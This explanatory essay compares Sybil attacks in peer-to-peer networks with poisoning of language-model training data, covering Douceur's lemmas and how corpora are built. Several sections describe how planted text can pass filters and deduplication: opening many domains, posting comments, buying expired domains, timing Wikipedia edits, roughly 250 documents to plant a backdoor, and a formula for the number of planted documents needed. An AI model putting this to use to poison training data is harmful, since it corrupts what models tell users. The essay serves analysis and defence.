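# Sybil attacks as a model for the manipulation of AI training data

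## Fake identities and the making of a training corpus

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence over a system. This works on systems that count participants but cannot check that they are distinct, such as online polls, product ratings and file-sharing networks. Security researchers have used the term since 2002, mostly for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers communicate directly without a central server to manage them.

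Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish under any number of names. Somebody who wants a model to repeat a claim could put it on hundreds of websites and hope the model picks it up. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites. This tactic looks a lot like a Sybil attack. Whether it is one depends on how identity works in a peer-to-peer network and on what happens to a web page before a model is trained on it.

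### One laptop, eleven votes

Suppose ten computers, or nodes, each hold a copy of the same file. A user wants to know what the file contains but has no reason to trust any one node, so she asks all ten and accepts the most common answer. Even if four of the ten are faulty, she still gets the right answer.

Now an attacker connects a laptop to the network and registers it eleven times under eleven names. The laptop reports the same altered contents under each name. The vote goes 11 to 10, and the user accepts the altered file. The attacker owns one of the eleven machines, about 9% of the hardware, but casts 52% of the votes.

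The count was correct, but the mistake was to treat 21 names as 21 separate parties. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the computer scientist John Douceur, distinguishes between entities and identities. An entity is the real actor, such as a person, machine or organisation. An identity is the name, key, account or domain that the entity presents. The user in the example never meets an entity and receives only messages that carry identities, which can take almost no effort to create. A common kind of identity is a short code computed from a cryptographic key, and anyone with a laptop can generate as many keys as they like.

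Cryptography lets a user be confident that today's node 7 is the same as yesterday's, because nobody can forge a message from node 7 without its key, but it doesn't help the user work out whether node 7 and node 8 belong to the same person. Several people can also share one identity. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, give the examples of friends who share a music account and sites where strangers pool their passwords.

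People build networks that depend on counting identities mostly because the alternatives are worse. Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar explain in *Accountability*, a 2001 book chapter on peer-to-peer systems, that peers come and go, that their operators may want to stay hidden, and that contracts rarely bind them. One response is to stop policing individual nodes and rely on redundancy, copying a file so widely that the system works despite some bad nodes. Douceur adds a second use of redundancy, in which a system splits a secret task among several nodes so that no single operator sees the whole.

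Redundancy is powerful only if the nodes fail independently. If each of ten nodes has a 10% chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that six or more are faulty at once is about 1 in 7,000. If one person runs all ten and has a 10% chance of being dishonest, that chance rises to 1 in 10, but the user sees ten agreeing answers in both cases.

The number of fake identities an attacker needs depends on what the system does with them, and it is not always a majority. Levine and colleagues note that two are enough to attack anonymity in Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through several relays. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks remain possible under any realistic conditions.

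### Where the name comes from

Douceur credits Brian Zill with suggesting the name. It refers to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.

The idea had an older name, "pseudospoofing". Detweiler (1993), in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, collected the messages in which the word first appeared, from an October 1993 quarrel on a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. Detweiler defined it as "misleading people into thinking that an identity is unique when it really isn't", and worried about its effect on opinion more than on files. Detweiler argued that people take cues from what they believe the majority thinks, so a handful of posters with many addresses could create a false consensus.

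Most of the replies were mockery, but one of the mockers, Nick Szabo, made the serious point that a forum is not a voting booth. On this view, a raw count of names was never a good measure of support. Szabo suggested counting how many people would write several distinct, reputable posts in favour of something. That was a sensible proxy in 1993, when each distinct post took somebody an evening, but it is much weaker now that a language model can write a thousand of them for very little money.

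### From web page to model

A training corpus is the text that developers use to train a language model. The leading companies say little about how they build theirs, so the best descriptions come from developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, gives document counts for almost every step of building the corpus.

| Step in building the web part of the corpus | Documents left |
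|---|---|
| Pages from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

So roughly one crawled document in eighty reaches the model. A useful question at each step is what anyone still knows about who wrote the text.

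A training corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program called a crawler visits web addresses and saves what it finds. The Allen Institute, like many developers, starts from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new crawl roughly every month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, or about 60 pages per domain.

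The archive's index has one row per page. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to querying the index, lists what each row contains, including the host, the language, the file type, whether the fetch succeeded, and a pointer to the stored page. The index has no column for an author. The raw archive does keep the full code of each page, as Hugging Face explains in its account of building FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. Any byline or hidden author tag is therefore still in the page at this point.

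Information about a page's author may not survive the next step, text extraction, in which software removes menus, adverts and page code and keeps the main text. A comparison table in *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known pipelines as extracting no metadata (structured facts about the page, such as its publication date): FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC. A line like "By Jane Smith" can remain in the main text, but only as text that anyone could have typed.

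The Allen Institute then filters the pages. It first drops those whose addresses appear on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then those that are too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. Of these filters, only the blocklist depends on where a page came from. It can only catch sites that already have a bad record, so it misses a site that opened last week.

Removing duplicates then takes out three quarters of what the filters leave. Two thirds of the documents that passed the filters were exact copies of others. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a steeper drop for a more recent corpus, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Most of this duplication need not be malicious, since crawlers return to the same sites repeatedly and sites republish each other's articles.

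For near-duplicates, the usual measure is how much two documents overlap. Software cuts each document into small pieces and computes

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of pieces that both documents contain divided by the number that appear in either. If two sites carry an article of 1,000 pieces and each adds 50 pieces of its own in headers and footers, the result is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, and a filter will normally treat the pages as copies.

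Deduplication reduces eleven domains with the same article to one document, so the pipeline does discount fake identities, but only those that publish the same or nearly the same text. *Olmo 3* keeps the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates, so the recorded address may belong to a site that copied the article rather than the one that first published it.

The same passage cites earlier research in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of good quality, presumably because people copy things worth reading. Using that signal would reward repetition. The Allen Institute discards it and relies on a quality classifier, a small program that scores each document. The classifier's examples of good text are chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and its examples of bad text come from a sample of ordinary web pages. It scores how a page reads, so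 a well-written falsehood on a new site can score as well as a accurate, equally well-written page on an old one.

In the next step, mixing, the developers sort the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, decide how much of each to use, and deliberately repeat some of the best documents. Web pages supply 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. A document's weight in training therefore depends on its topic and apparent quality, and hardly at all on who produced it.

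The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in all this text. Little information about a document's origin remains. In *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a corpus with pages from 2025, each text has a web address, a language score, a crawl date and a pointer to the archive file. The model normally trains on the text without this metadata.

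Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of examples to turn it into an assistant. They choose these sets themselves, which gives them more control, though sometimes less than they might hope. An early blog post, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, complained that volunteers share and edit popular fine-tuning sets, and that nobody strictly tracks where the examples came from.

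The nearest thing to an identity in a web corpus is the address, which is a poor guide to how many entities produced the text. Reddit is one domain with millions of authors, while eleven separate domains may all have the same author.

### Three ways to plant text

Planted text is text that somebody puts on the web to change what a model learns. Planting it takes no break-in because, as vgel.me observed, you post it in public and at worst have to get it past a deduplication script. Where you post it still makes a difference.

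The most direct method is to open many sites. Each new domain is a new identity, and the owner controls everything on it. This most closely matches the laptop with eleven names, except that domains cost money and crawlers have to find the new sites.

A second method is to post in comment sections and forums on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this with pages from a real crawl in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Only a few percent of the pages had comments, and the filters removed most of those pages. They estimated that comments could still reach a larger share of a corpus than Wikipedia does. Replacing the natural comments with planted ones had no significant effect on whether a page passed. This makes sense because the filters judge whole pages, and a comment is a small part of one.

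Comments also multiply identities, and the attacker may not need fake accounts. One person who comments on 500 blogs under the same username appears in the corpus at 500 different web addresses, each belonging to a real site with a real owner.

The third method is to take over a site that people already trust. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways to do this. The first is to buy domain names whose leases have lapsed, which anyone can do. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets that list picture addresses with captions. The second is to edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot.

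The $60 figure doesn't apply directly to text. Those image datasets store only addresses, so anyone who downloads the images after a domain changes hands gets whatever the new owner serves. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't alter last year's archive. But the next crawl will collect the new owner's pages under the old address, and nothing in the record will show that the author has changed.

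A takeover leaves the number of identities where it was. One trusted name changes hands, which is closer to impersonation than to a Sybil attack, and a limit on how many names each person may hold would do nothing to stop it. The remedies that Carlini and colleagues propose are accordingly of another sort: checks that a file has not changed since the dataset's maker first saw it, and snapshots at unpredictable times. (The line does blur. Someone who bought up 500 lapsed domains would hold 500 identities, however old they were.)

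The comparison fits new sites and comments better. How many apparent sources does one party need to gain undue influence over a model? In the file vote it needed eleven, because the majority decided and there were ten honest nodes. A training corpus has no such rule. In experiments that Graf and colleagues cite, planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase does, took about 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, so the threshold does not seem to depend on a majority.

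## What has been proved about telling identities apart

The user who accepted the altered file could have made each node prove that it was a separate machine before counting its answer. Douceur established the limits of such tests in four lemmas with short proofs. The tests work in principle, but they require conditions that hardly any large network meets.

### Douceur's model

In Douceur's model, every entity connects to a shared broadcast medium, which he calls a cloud. Each message reaches all the other entities within a bounded time and carries no indication of which connection it came from. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources permit, including presenting extra, counterfeit identities. Ideally, a correct entity would accept every legitimate identity and no counterfeits.

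Nobody in the model can break standard cryptography, so an attacker can invent identities but can't steal them. There is no central authority to ask. Douceur also rules out private cables between entities, because an entity with one would already know that a distinct machine was at the other end.

In the model, messages always arrive and the attacker can't jam the network, which makes defence easier. A defence that fails under these conditions will hardly succeed against an attacker who can also block messages.

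A correct entity can then judge a stranger either by testing it directly (Lemmas 1 and 2) or by letting identities it has already accepted vouch for it (Lemmas 3 and 4).

### Testing strangers

Two strangers on a network can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. The tester therefore gives every identity a task that uses up a scarce resource. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so any stronger machine will have spare capacity that it can put toward passing as additional identities.

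Lemma 1 shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities, rounded down. This follows because presenting one identity takes no more resources than the weakest member has. Suppose the weakest member is an old phone that does a million units of work a second and the attacker's machine does 50 million. The attacker can then present 50 identities, which is a third of the total in a network with 100 honest members.

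Lemma 1 gives the least that an attacker can achieve, and a good test can limit the attacker to that minimum. Douceur describes tests for three resources. For communication, the tester broadcasts a request and accepts only replies that arrive within a set time. For storage, it sends each identity a different large block of incompressible data and later asks for small excerpts. For computation, it sets a puzzle.

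The puzzle relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The only known way to get a particular kind of output is to keep trying inputs. The tester picks a large random number $y$ and asks the identity to find $x$ and $z$ such that

$$\operatorname{LSB}_n\big(\operatorname{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z)\big)=0.$$

The bars join the three values end to end, and $\operatorname{LSB}_n$ means the last $n$ bits, so the hash must end in $n$ zeros. Each attempt has a 1 in $2^n$ chance of success. With $n=20$ the solver needs about a million attempts on average, and with $n=21$ about two million. The tester needs only one hash to check the answer. Since $y$ is new each time, nobody can solve the puzzle in advance.

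All of this works only if the tester examines everyone at once. Otherwise, by Lemma 2, a single attacker can present any number of identities. Suppose the puzzle takes a laptop ten minutes and the tester admits newcomers whenever they arrive. An attacker with one laptop can solve a puzzle under one name, be accepted, and start again under another, reaching 144 identities by the end of the first day and about a thousand by the end of the week.

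Douceur sees no way around this for computing speed or bandwidth, because a machine regains full use of both as soon as the test ends. Storage is different because data takes up space for as long as a machine keeps it, so the tester can keep requesting new excerpts indefinitely. If each identity must hold 900 gigabytes and the attacker has a 1,000-gigabyte disk, the attacker must delete most of the first identity's data to add a second, and the next few requests will expose the deletion.

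But every honest member has also had to give up 900 gigabytes. Douceur suggests that the tester could make some use of this space by sending data it actually wants stored, compressed and then encrypted with a different key for each identity so that no two blocks match.

### Letting members vouch for newcomers

Members of a large network would rather not test everyone themselves. They can instead accept a newcomer if at least $q$ existing members vouch for it.

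Lemma 3 says that attackers who get $q$ identities accepted can then admit as many others as they like. They can do this by being $q$ in number. A smaller group can do it too, if its combined resources match those of $q+|F|$ minimal machines, where $|F|$ is the number of attackers. (The extra $|F|$ allows for rounding, since each attacker may have a bit left over that is too small to pay for another identity.)

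With $q=10$, a lone attacker needs a machine 11 times as powerful as the weakest member's. Direct testing would limit that machine to 11 identities. Under vouching, it passes ten tests, and those ten identities can then vouch for any number of untested ones. Douceur had in mind the "web of trust" in PGP, an encryption program whose users sign one another's keys.

Lemma 4 is more surprising, because the attacker needs no extra power at all. Suppose there are $|C|$ correct entities and they test newcomers at times of their own choosing. Then even the weakest possible attacker can present

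$$g=\left\lfloor \frac{|C|}{q}\right\rfloor$$

identities. With 1,000 honest nodes and $q=10$, that comes to 100. The attacker divides the honest nodes into 100 groups of ten. It shows its first name to the first group, passes their tests, and then uses the same machine to show a second name to the second group, and so on. At the end, each of the 100 names has ten honest vouchers behind it. No honest node has tested more than one of the names or broken any rule.

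To prevent this, all the honest nodes would have to test newcomers at the same time, so every newcomer would have to answer many testers at once. A newcomer's ability to do so depends on the resource being tested.

| Resource tested | Can the test continue over time? | Can an honest node satisfy many testers at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | No | Yes in the model, because every reply is a broadcast; harder on real networks |
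| Storage | Yes | Probably not, because space used for one tester is unavailable to another |
| Computation | No | Yes, by combining the puzzles |

So storage, the one resource that gets around Lemma 2, is the one that probably can't support vouching.

The puzzle has both an $x$ and a $z$ so that a node can combine puzzles from several testers. A node that receives the numbers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from $m$ testers strings them together and looks for a single $w$ that makes the hash of the whole string end in $n$ zeros. It then gives every tester the same string, cut in a different place so that the tester's own number is between $x$ and $z$. An attacker could try to use this method to answer for fifty fakes by solving one puzzle, but a tester who had challenged several of those fakes would notice that their solutions, put back together, were identical.

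Douceur sums up the damage with a ratio. A system that can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities can tolerate only φ/g of bad entities, when each can present g identities. Take the 1,000 honest nodes again and let the system survive as long as no more than a third of the identities are bad. If attackers had one identity each, it could cope with 500 of them. With 100 identities each, it can cope with five. (The ratio itself would give about three, since it ignores the way fakes also swell the total.)

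### What the result covers

The lemmas give three conditions for keeping out fake identities without an authority. All entities must have nearly the same resources. Everyone must test all identities at the same time. And where members vouch for newcomers, the number required to vouch must exceed the number of failures in the whole system. Douceur proved what goes wrong when these conditions fail, but the claim that they can't hold in a large distributed system is a judgement about real networks. It is a sound judgement, since the same network may contain an old phone and a data centre.

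Making participants burn computing power has limited use against Sybil attacks, although many researchers have read the result as a sign that it has none, according to James Aspnes in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020). By Lemma 1, such tests can hold an attacker to ρ identities. How bad that is depends on ρ and on the number of honest members. Douceur allows that some systems may be able to live with a lower tolerance for attackers.

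The lemmas are also about whether a system admits fake identities, which doesn't always matter. Levine and colleagues point out that extra identities gain an attacker little when an answer is easy to check. A thousand fake nodes can't convince anyone that they have factored a large number unless they really have. The user with the file needed a vote only because she couldn't check the contents herself, and a reader of an unfamiliar claim on the web usually can't check it either.

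The exception for a trusted authority applies to many systems that look decentralised. Douceur's examples include CFS, a storage network that identifies each computer partly by its internet address and so relies on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of addresses. SFS, a file system, builds its names on domain names and so relies on the bodies that run the domain name system. EMBASSY uses keys built into hardware, which means trusting the company behind the hardware.

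Relying on such a body can be reasonable, but designers who don't realise they are doing it may lose its protection when a change is made for other purposes. When Douceur wrote, engineers had proposed privacy extensions to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. These would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

To prevent a Sybil attack, an authority has to limit how many identities each entity can hold. The domain name system ensures that each domain has one holder at a time, which helps against impersonation, but it doesn't limit how many domains one holder may have. Douceur assumes an authority that gives each entity exactly one identity but, as Levine and colleagues note, offers no method for doing this. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, and then find and cancel identities that are lost or stolen.

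### When an attack is worth the money

If nobody can rule out fake identities, the next best thing is to make them a bad investment. Margolin and Levine took this approach in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*. For each application and each goal an attacker might have, they define a critical value. The attack is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{\text{value of the goal}}{\text{cost of one identity}} > \text{critical value}.$$

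In the simplest case, the critical value is the number of identities the attack needs. Outvoting ten honest nodes takes eleven identities, so if each costs $5, altering the file has to be worth more than $55 to the attacker. With 1,000 honest nodes, that threshold rises to $5,005. In a system like Tor, where two identities can be enough, a $5 charge provides almost no protection.

In a vote, each honest person who joins increases the number of fake votes an attacker needs, but the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model seems to stay at about 250, however many honest people publish.

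The timing of payment also matters, and Margolin and Levine recommend charging a recurring fee for each identity rather than a single fee on entry. An attacker who pays $1 once for an identity and uses it in a hundred votes pays one cent per vote. With a fee of $1 per vote, the same votes would cost $100. Requiring a puzzle on entry is closer to a single entry fee than it looks, because most of the expense is for hardware that the attacker can reuse.

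In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into two theorems. They define $C(s,T)$ as the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of $s$ participants over $T$ periods. The first theorem covers resources that an attacker can split among identities, move between them and keep from one period to the next, such as computer hardware and invested money. It applies to systems where influence depends only on the total held. If coordinating the fake identities is cheap, the attacker pays for the resource once and the cost per identity per period falls towards zero.

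The second theorem covers resources that the attacker has to provide afresh for each identity in each period and can't transfer. If each unit costs $r$, then

$$C(s,T)\ge r\,s\,T.$$

If $r$ is $1, maintaining 100 fake identities for a year, with one period per day, costs about $100 for the first kind of resource and at least $36,500 for the second.

The second proof follows almost directly from the definition, so the hard part is finding a real resource that fits it. Maleki and colleagues suggest a person's live attention, or a device that can act only at a limited speed, but they note that people sell their verified accounts or hire others to do the work, and that automation increases how much one person can appear to do. They say that how quickly these problems weaken the guarantee is an open question.

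An attacker can also rent the resource instead of owning it. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) recalls Budish's earlier finding that attacks on the major blockchains are surprisingly cheap, because the attacker bears the cost of the resources only while the attack lasts. Renting suits an attacker who needs influence only for an afternoon, but one who needs it for years still benefits from buying hardware that can be reused.

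Honest participants have neither option, since they have to be ready all the time. Aspnes sets out a pessimistic argument based on this, which computer scientists passed around for years. Honest members must spend about as much as an attacker would, and that amount must exceed the value of what they are protecting. They must also spend it every time, while the attacker can wait and strike once, so the defence soon costs more than what it protects is worth.

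Bitcoin gets around part of this problem by paying participants for their computing work. Aspnes doesn't think Bitcoin refutes the argument, and suspects that Bitcoin survives partly because it is so large.

### What changes with different assumptions

*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) proved that honest members can use much less of their resources than the attacker does, rather than having to match the attacker as the pessimistic argument assumes. The paper's algorithm, Ergo, relies on a cap on the attacker's share of the whole system's resources, whereas Douceur compared each attacker with the weakest honest member.

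Ergo requires each newcomer to solve a puzzle, which gets harder as more identities join. The puzzle's difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined just before the newcomer, counted over roughly the time one honest newcomer normally takes to arrive. In quiet periods, joining takes almost no work. If an attacker sends in 100 fakes for each honest newcomer, the fakes must do $1+2+\dots+100$, or about 5,000, units of work in total, and the honest newcomer must do about 100.

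Ergo also deals with Lemma 2. Whenever arrivals and departures since the last check exceed an eleventh of the membership, every member must solve an easy puzzle in the same short round, and Ergo removes anyone who fails. A machine that collected its identities one at a time can't keep them all through that round.

If the attacker can solve at most 1/18 of the puzzles in a round, fakes stay below 1/6 of the membership with high probability. The numbers fit together quite simply: even if everyone who joins between two checks is a fake, the share rises from 1/18 to roughly 13%. Honest members spend at a rate of order

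$$\sqrt{TJ}+J,$$

where $T$ is the attacker's rate of spending and $J$ is the rate at which honest members join. An attacker who spends 100 times as much therefore raises the honest bill about tenfold.

None of this contradicts Lemma 1. A machine 50 times as powerful as an old phone can still hold 50 identities, but the theorem assumes enough honest members for 50 to be a small share. It also requires closely synchronised clocks and a server or small committee to run the tests, which is the sort of coordination Douceur thought unrealistic at scale. The theorem's bound contains factors that grow steeply when honest members arrive in bursts.

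Some tasks don't need an honest majority. *PoW-Based Distributed Cryptography with No Trusted Setup* (Andrychowicz and Dziembowski, 2015) gives a protocol for broadcast, which means getting all the honest parties to agree on what a sender sent even if the sender cheats. The protocol assumes limits on computing power but needs no trusted authority, and it works even when the honest parties have much less computing power than the attacker. The honest parties can still agree on a message that is false.

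A more radical approach adds information that Douceur left out. In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod start from the fact that every computer has a physical location. Replies take time to travel, so a machine can appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't appear nearer, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

Suppose there are two honest computers, A and B, and one attacker who is less than half as far from A as B is. The attacker can invent any number of identities near A, but none that answer quickly enough to seem equally close to B. A user who stores a file with five identities near A and five near B therefore has at least five honest copies. She can't tell which five they are, but she doesn't need to know that to store the file safely. Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test, because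 it gives a minimum number of distinct entities in a group without deciding whether any particular pair is distinct.

Bazzi and Konjevod also prove stronger versions of their result. With three honest measuring stations, called beacons, that can secretly vary the range of their signals, $k$ attackers inside the triangle they form can appear at no more than $k^2$ places. So if applicants show up at 100 places and there are at most five attackers, at least 75 of those places belong to honest machines. They also show that beacons accepted earlier can safely help admit newcomers. Lemma 4 rules this out in Douceur's model, but in that model nobody has a location.

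Geography limits the method in practice. Most of the stronger guarantees hold only if the applicant is inside the area that the beacons surround. Machines on one office network all seem to be in the same place, and Bazzi and Konjevod admit they have no fully satisfactory answer to an attacker who controls message routes. Aspnes adds that the idea was never widely adopted and that an attacker with hijacked computers in many places could probably defeat it today.

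That objection applies well beyond location tests. Aspnes doesn't count an attack by a network of hijacked computers as a Sybil attack, because ten million hijacked machines really are ten million bad nodes. Puzzles, storage tests and beacons can at best show that there are many machines, not who controls them, so somebody who rents a server in each of 500 cities can pass a location test 500 times without cheating. An owner of 500 websites could do the same, and for a training corpus the problem is that they have a common owner. A crawler can't run even these tests, because it saves pages that people may have written years ago, and their authors are no longer around to solve a puzzle.

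## What counts as a vote in a training corpus

The user who asked ten computers for a file was holding a vote. Each computer gave one answer, and the most common answer won. Training a language model also responds to how often a claim appears, although nobody counts which claims have the most support. The parts of the file vote have rough counterparts in a training corpus.

| Part | File-sharing network | Training corpus |
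|---|---|---|
| Voter | Whoever runs a node | Whoever writes or commissions a text |
| Identity | The node's key | A web address, or a username in a comment section |
| Vote | The node's answer | A document or passage that makes a claim |
| Tally | The user counts answers | The model learns to predict the text |
| Honest majority | Needed for the right answer to win | No fixed threshold |

The vote is the part of a Sybil attack that corresponds least well to training data. In the network, a second answer from the same node isn't counted, so the attacker had to invent identities. Each document in a corpus counts as a separate vote, even when many come from the same source. One site can publish a thousand pages that make the same claim, and the model may train on all of them if they differ enough to survive deduplication.

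Extra domains still help an attacker, because a blocklist entry removes a whole site and a crawler takes a limited number of pages from each. At Common Crawl's average of about 60 pages per domain, an attacker would need about 100 domains to get 6,000 pages into one crawl.

### How training counts

In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty.

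Suppose 100 documents contain the same sentence about an obscure composer's birthplace, identical up to the last word. Eighty say Graz and 20 say Linz. If the model gives Graz probability $q$ and Linz $1-q$, its total penalty is

$$L(q)=-80\ln q-20\ln(1-q).$$

The penalty is smallest, at about 50, where $80/q=20/(1-q)$, which gives $q=0.8$. A model that assigned Graz a probability of 99% would have a penalty of about 93, mostly from the 20 documents that name Linz. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by matching the frequencies in the documents, whichever town is correct.

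This is closer to proportional representation than to majority rule. The answer a reader sees depends on how the program picks a word. If it always takes the most probable one, it answers Graz every time and the other 20 documents have no visible effect. If it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, one answer in five is Linz. Later fine-tuning can change these probabilities.

An attacker who faces $n$ honest documents on a question and wants a share $s$ of the probability needs

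$$m=\frac{ns}{1-s}$$

planted ones. For an even split, that means ten documents against ten, or 10,000 against 10,000. The size of the whole corpus doesn't appear in the formula. On a subject that nobody else has written about, a single document has the whole vote.

The derivation assumes that the text leading up to the claim is identical everywhere and that the model has the capacity and training to reach the minimum. Real pages differ, and a model can use those differences. If 20 planted pages share a peculiar tone, the model may mainly learn to associate the claim with that tone, and may seldom repeat it when asked a neutrally worded question. Votes also differ in weight. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured formal, well-written text with few spelling errors over competing text. This preference offers little protection against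 planted pages, because anyone can use a language model to polish them.

Frequency matters in a real corpus. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the open model OLMo-7B could recall 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. In English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't, classifying 82% of them correctly.

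Those counts are rough, since a page can mention France and Paris without saying that one is the capital of the other. No competing answers were counted either, so the result is more about how much exposure a model needs than about how it chooses between conflicting answers. Because some facts were common in English, the model recalled them even in languages where they were rare. Documents in one language can therefore affect what a model recalls in another, although Liu and colleagues found that this effect was limited and occurred mostly in certain relations involving names.

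The cleanest test for disputes comes from small models trained on contradictory mathematics. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built a corpus of 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and the other half to all the possible errors combined.

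With random errors, the largest model in this test, at 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), assigned the correct solution a probability of 59%, a modest preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference, partly because they assigned some probability to answers that appeared nowhere in the corpus. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size assigned the correct solution a probability between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. At equal length, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 49.3%.

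One consistent false rule did less well. It corrupted only the first multiplication, left the rest of the working intact, and lost to the truth by about 56 to 44. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. These models are also tiny. A current model that can do the algebra can reject a wrong solution without counting votes, but it can't work out by reasoning where a stranger went to university.

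Pham and colleagues studied almost exactly that case. They invented 2,000 people and wrote two biographies for half of them, identical except for one detail, such as the university. They trained existing models further on these texts and measured the models' uncertainty at each layer, the successive stages of calculation that lead to an answer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell steadily until about layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards zero when the training data contained only one version, but rose again when there were two, as probability spread over the competing answers. The model had kept both claims, as frequency matching predicts.

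*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) asked three chat models to estimate, from 0 to 100, how often people make statements of a given type. These estimates helped predict how the same models labelled the statements in a fact-checking task. This is weak evidence that models treat common claims as true, since a model might judge how common a statement is by how plausible it sounds.

### Why scattered errors do less harm

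Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this makes the model look better than it is. If the model gives half the probability to the correct answer and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data.

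The correct solution won 47% of the comparisons when one false rule supplied the errors, and 79% when there were two false rules, chosen at random for each problem. Its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

This is a flaw in the test, but it helps people who ask a model questions. Honest people who get a date wrong tend to give different wrong dates, so the right date can be the most common answer even when most of the documents are mistaken. Suppose 40 documents give the right year and 60 give wrong ones, spread evenly over 12 years. Each wrong year gets 5% and the right one gets 40%. If one person had written all 60 of those documents to make readers believe in a particular wrong year, that year would win with 60%.

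Having many sources can protect a model that only counts how often a claim appears, provided that the sources' mistakes are not coordinated. A Sybil attack removes that protection because one actor controls many sources that appear to be independent.

### What a repeated claim is worth

Matching frequencies would be harmless if every extra document made a claim more likely to be true. Philosophers have debated the related question of whether someone who can't judge a dispute between experts should side with the majority.

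Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes two cases in which extra voices seem to add nothing. In the first, a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes. In the second, someone hears a rumour from four people who all picked it up uncritically from the same place.

Goldman turns this into a calculation. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two sources asserting it. Hearing both should multiply the odds on $H$ by

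$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The first fraction is how much $X$'s report alone shifts the odds, and the second is how much $Y$'s report shifts them further. A disciple is certain to repeat the guru's claim whether it is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the disciple's report doesn't change the odds.

The copying can be partial. Suppose a website reprints 40% of a news agency's stories and chooses them without regard to accuracy. The second fraction is then 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. $Y$ adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat $X$'s claim when the claim is true than when the claim is false.

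Take a yes-or-no question on which each source is right 70% of the time, and start from even odds. One report multiplies the odds by 7/3, which makes the claim 70% likely. Three independent reports multiply them by

$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^3\approx 12.7,$$

which makes it about 93% likely. One report and two blind copies multiply them by 7/3, so the claim stays at 70%. A model that matches frequencies sees three documents in both cases.

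Planted text can be even weaker evidence. If its publisher would print the claim whether or not it was true, the first fraction is also 1, and a thousand copies do not change the odds.

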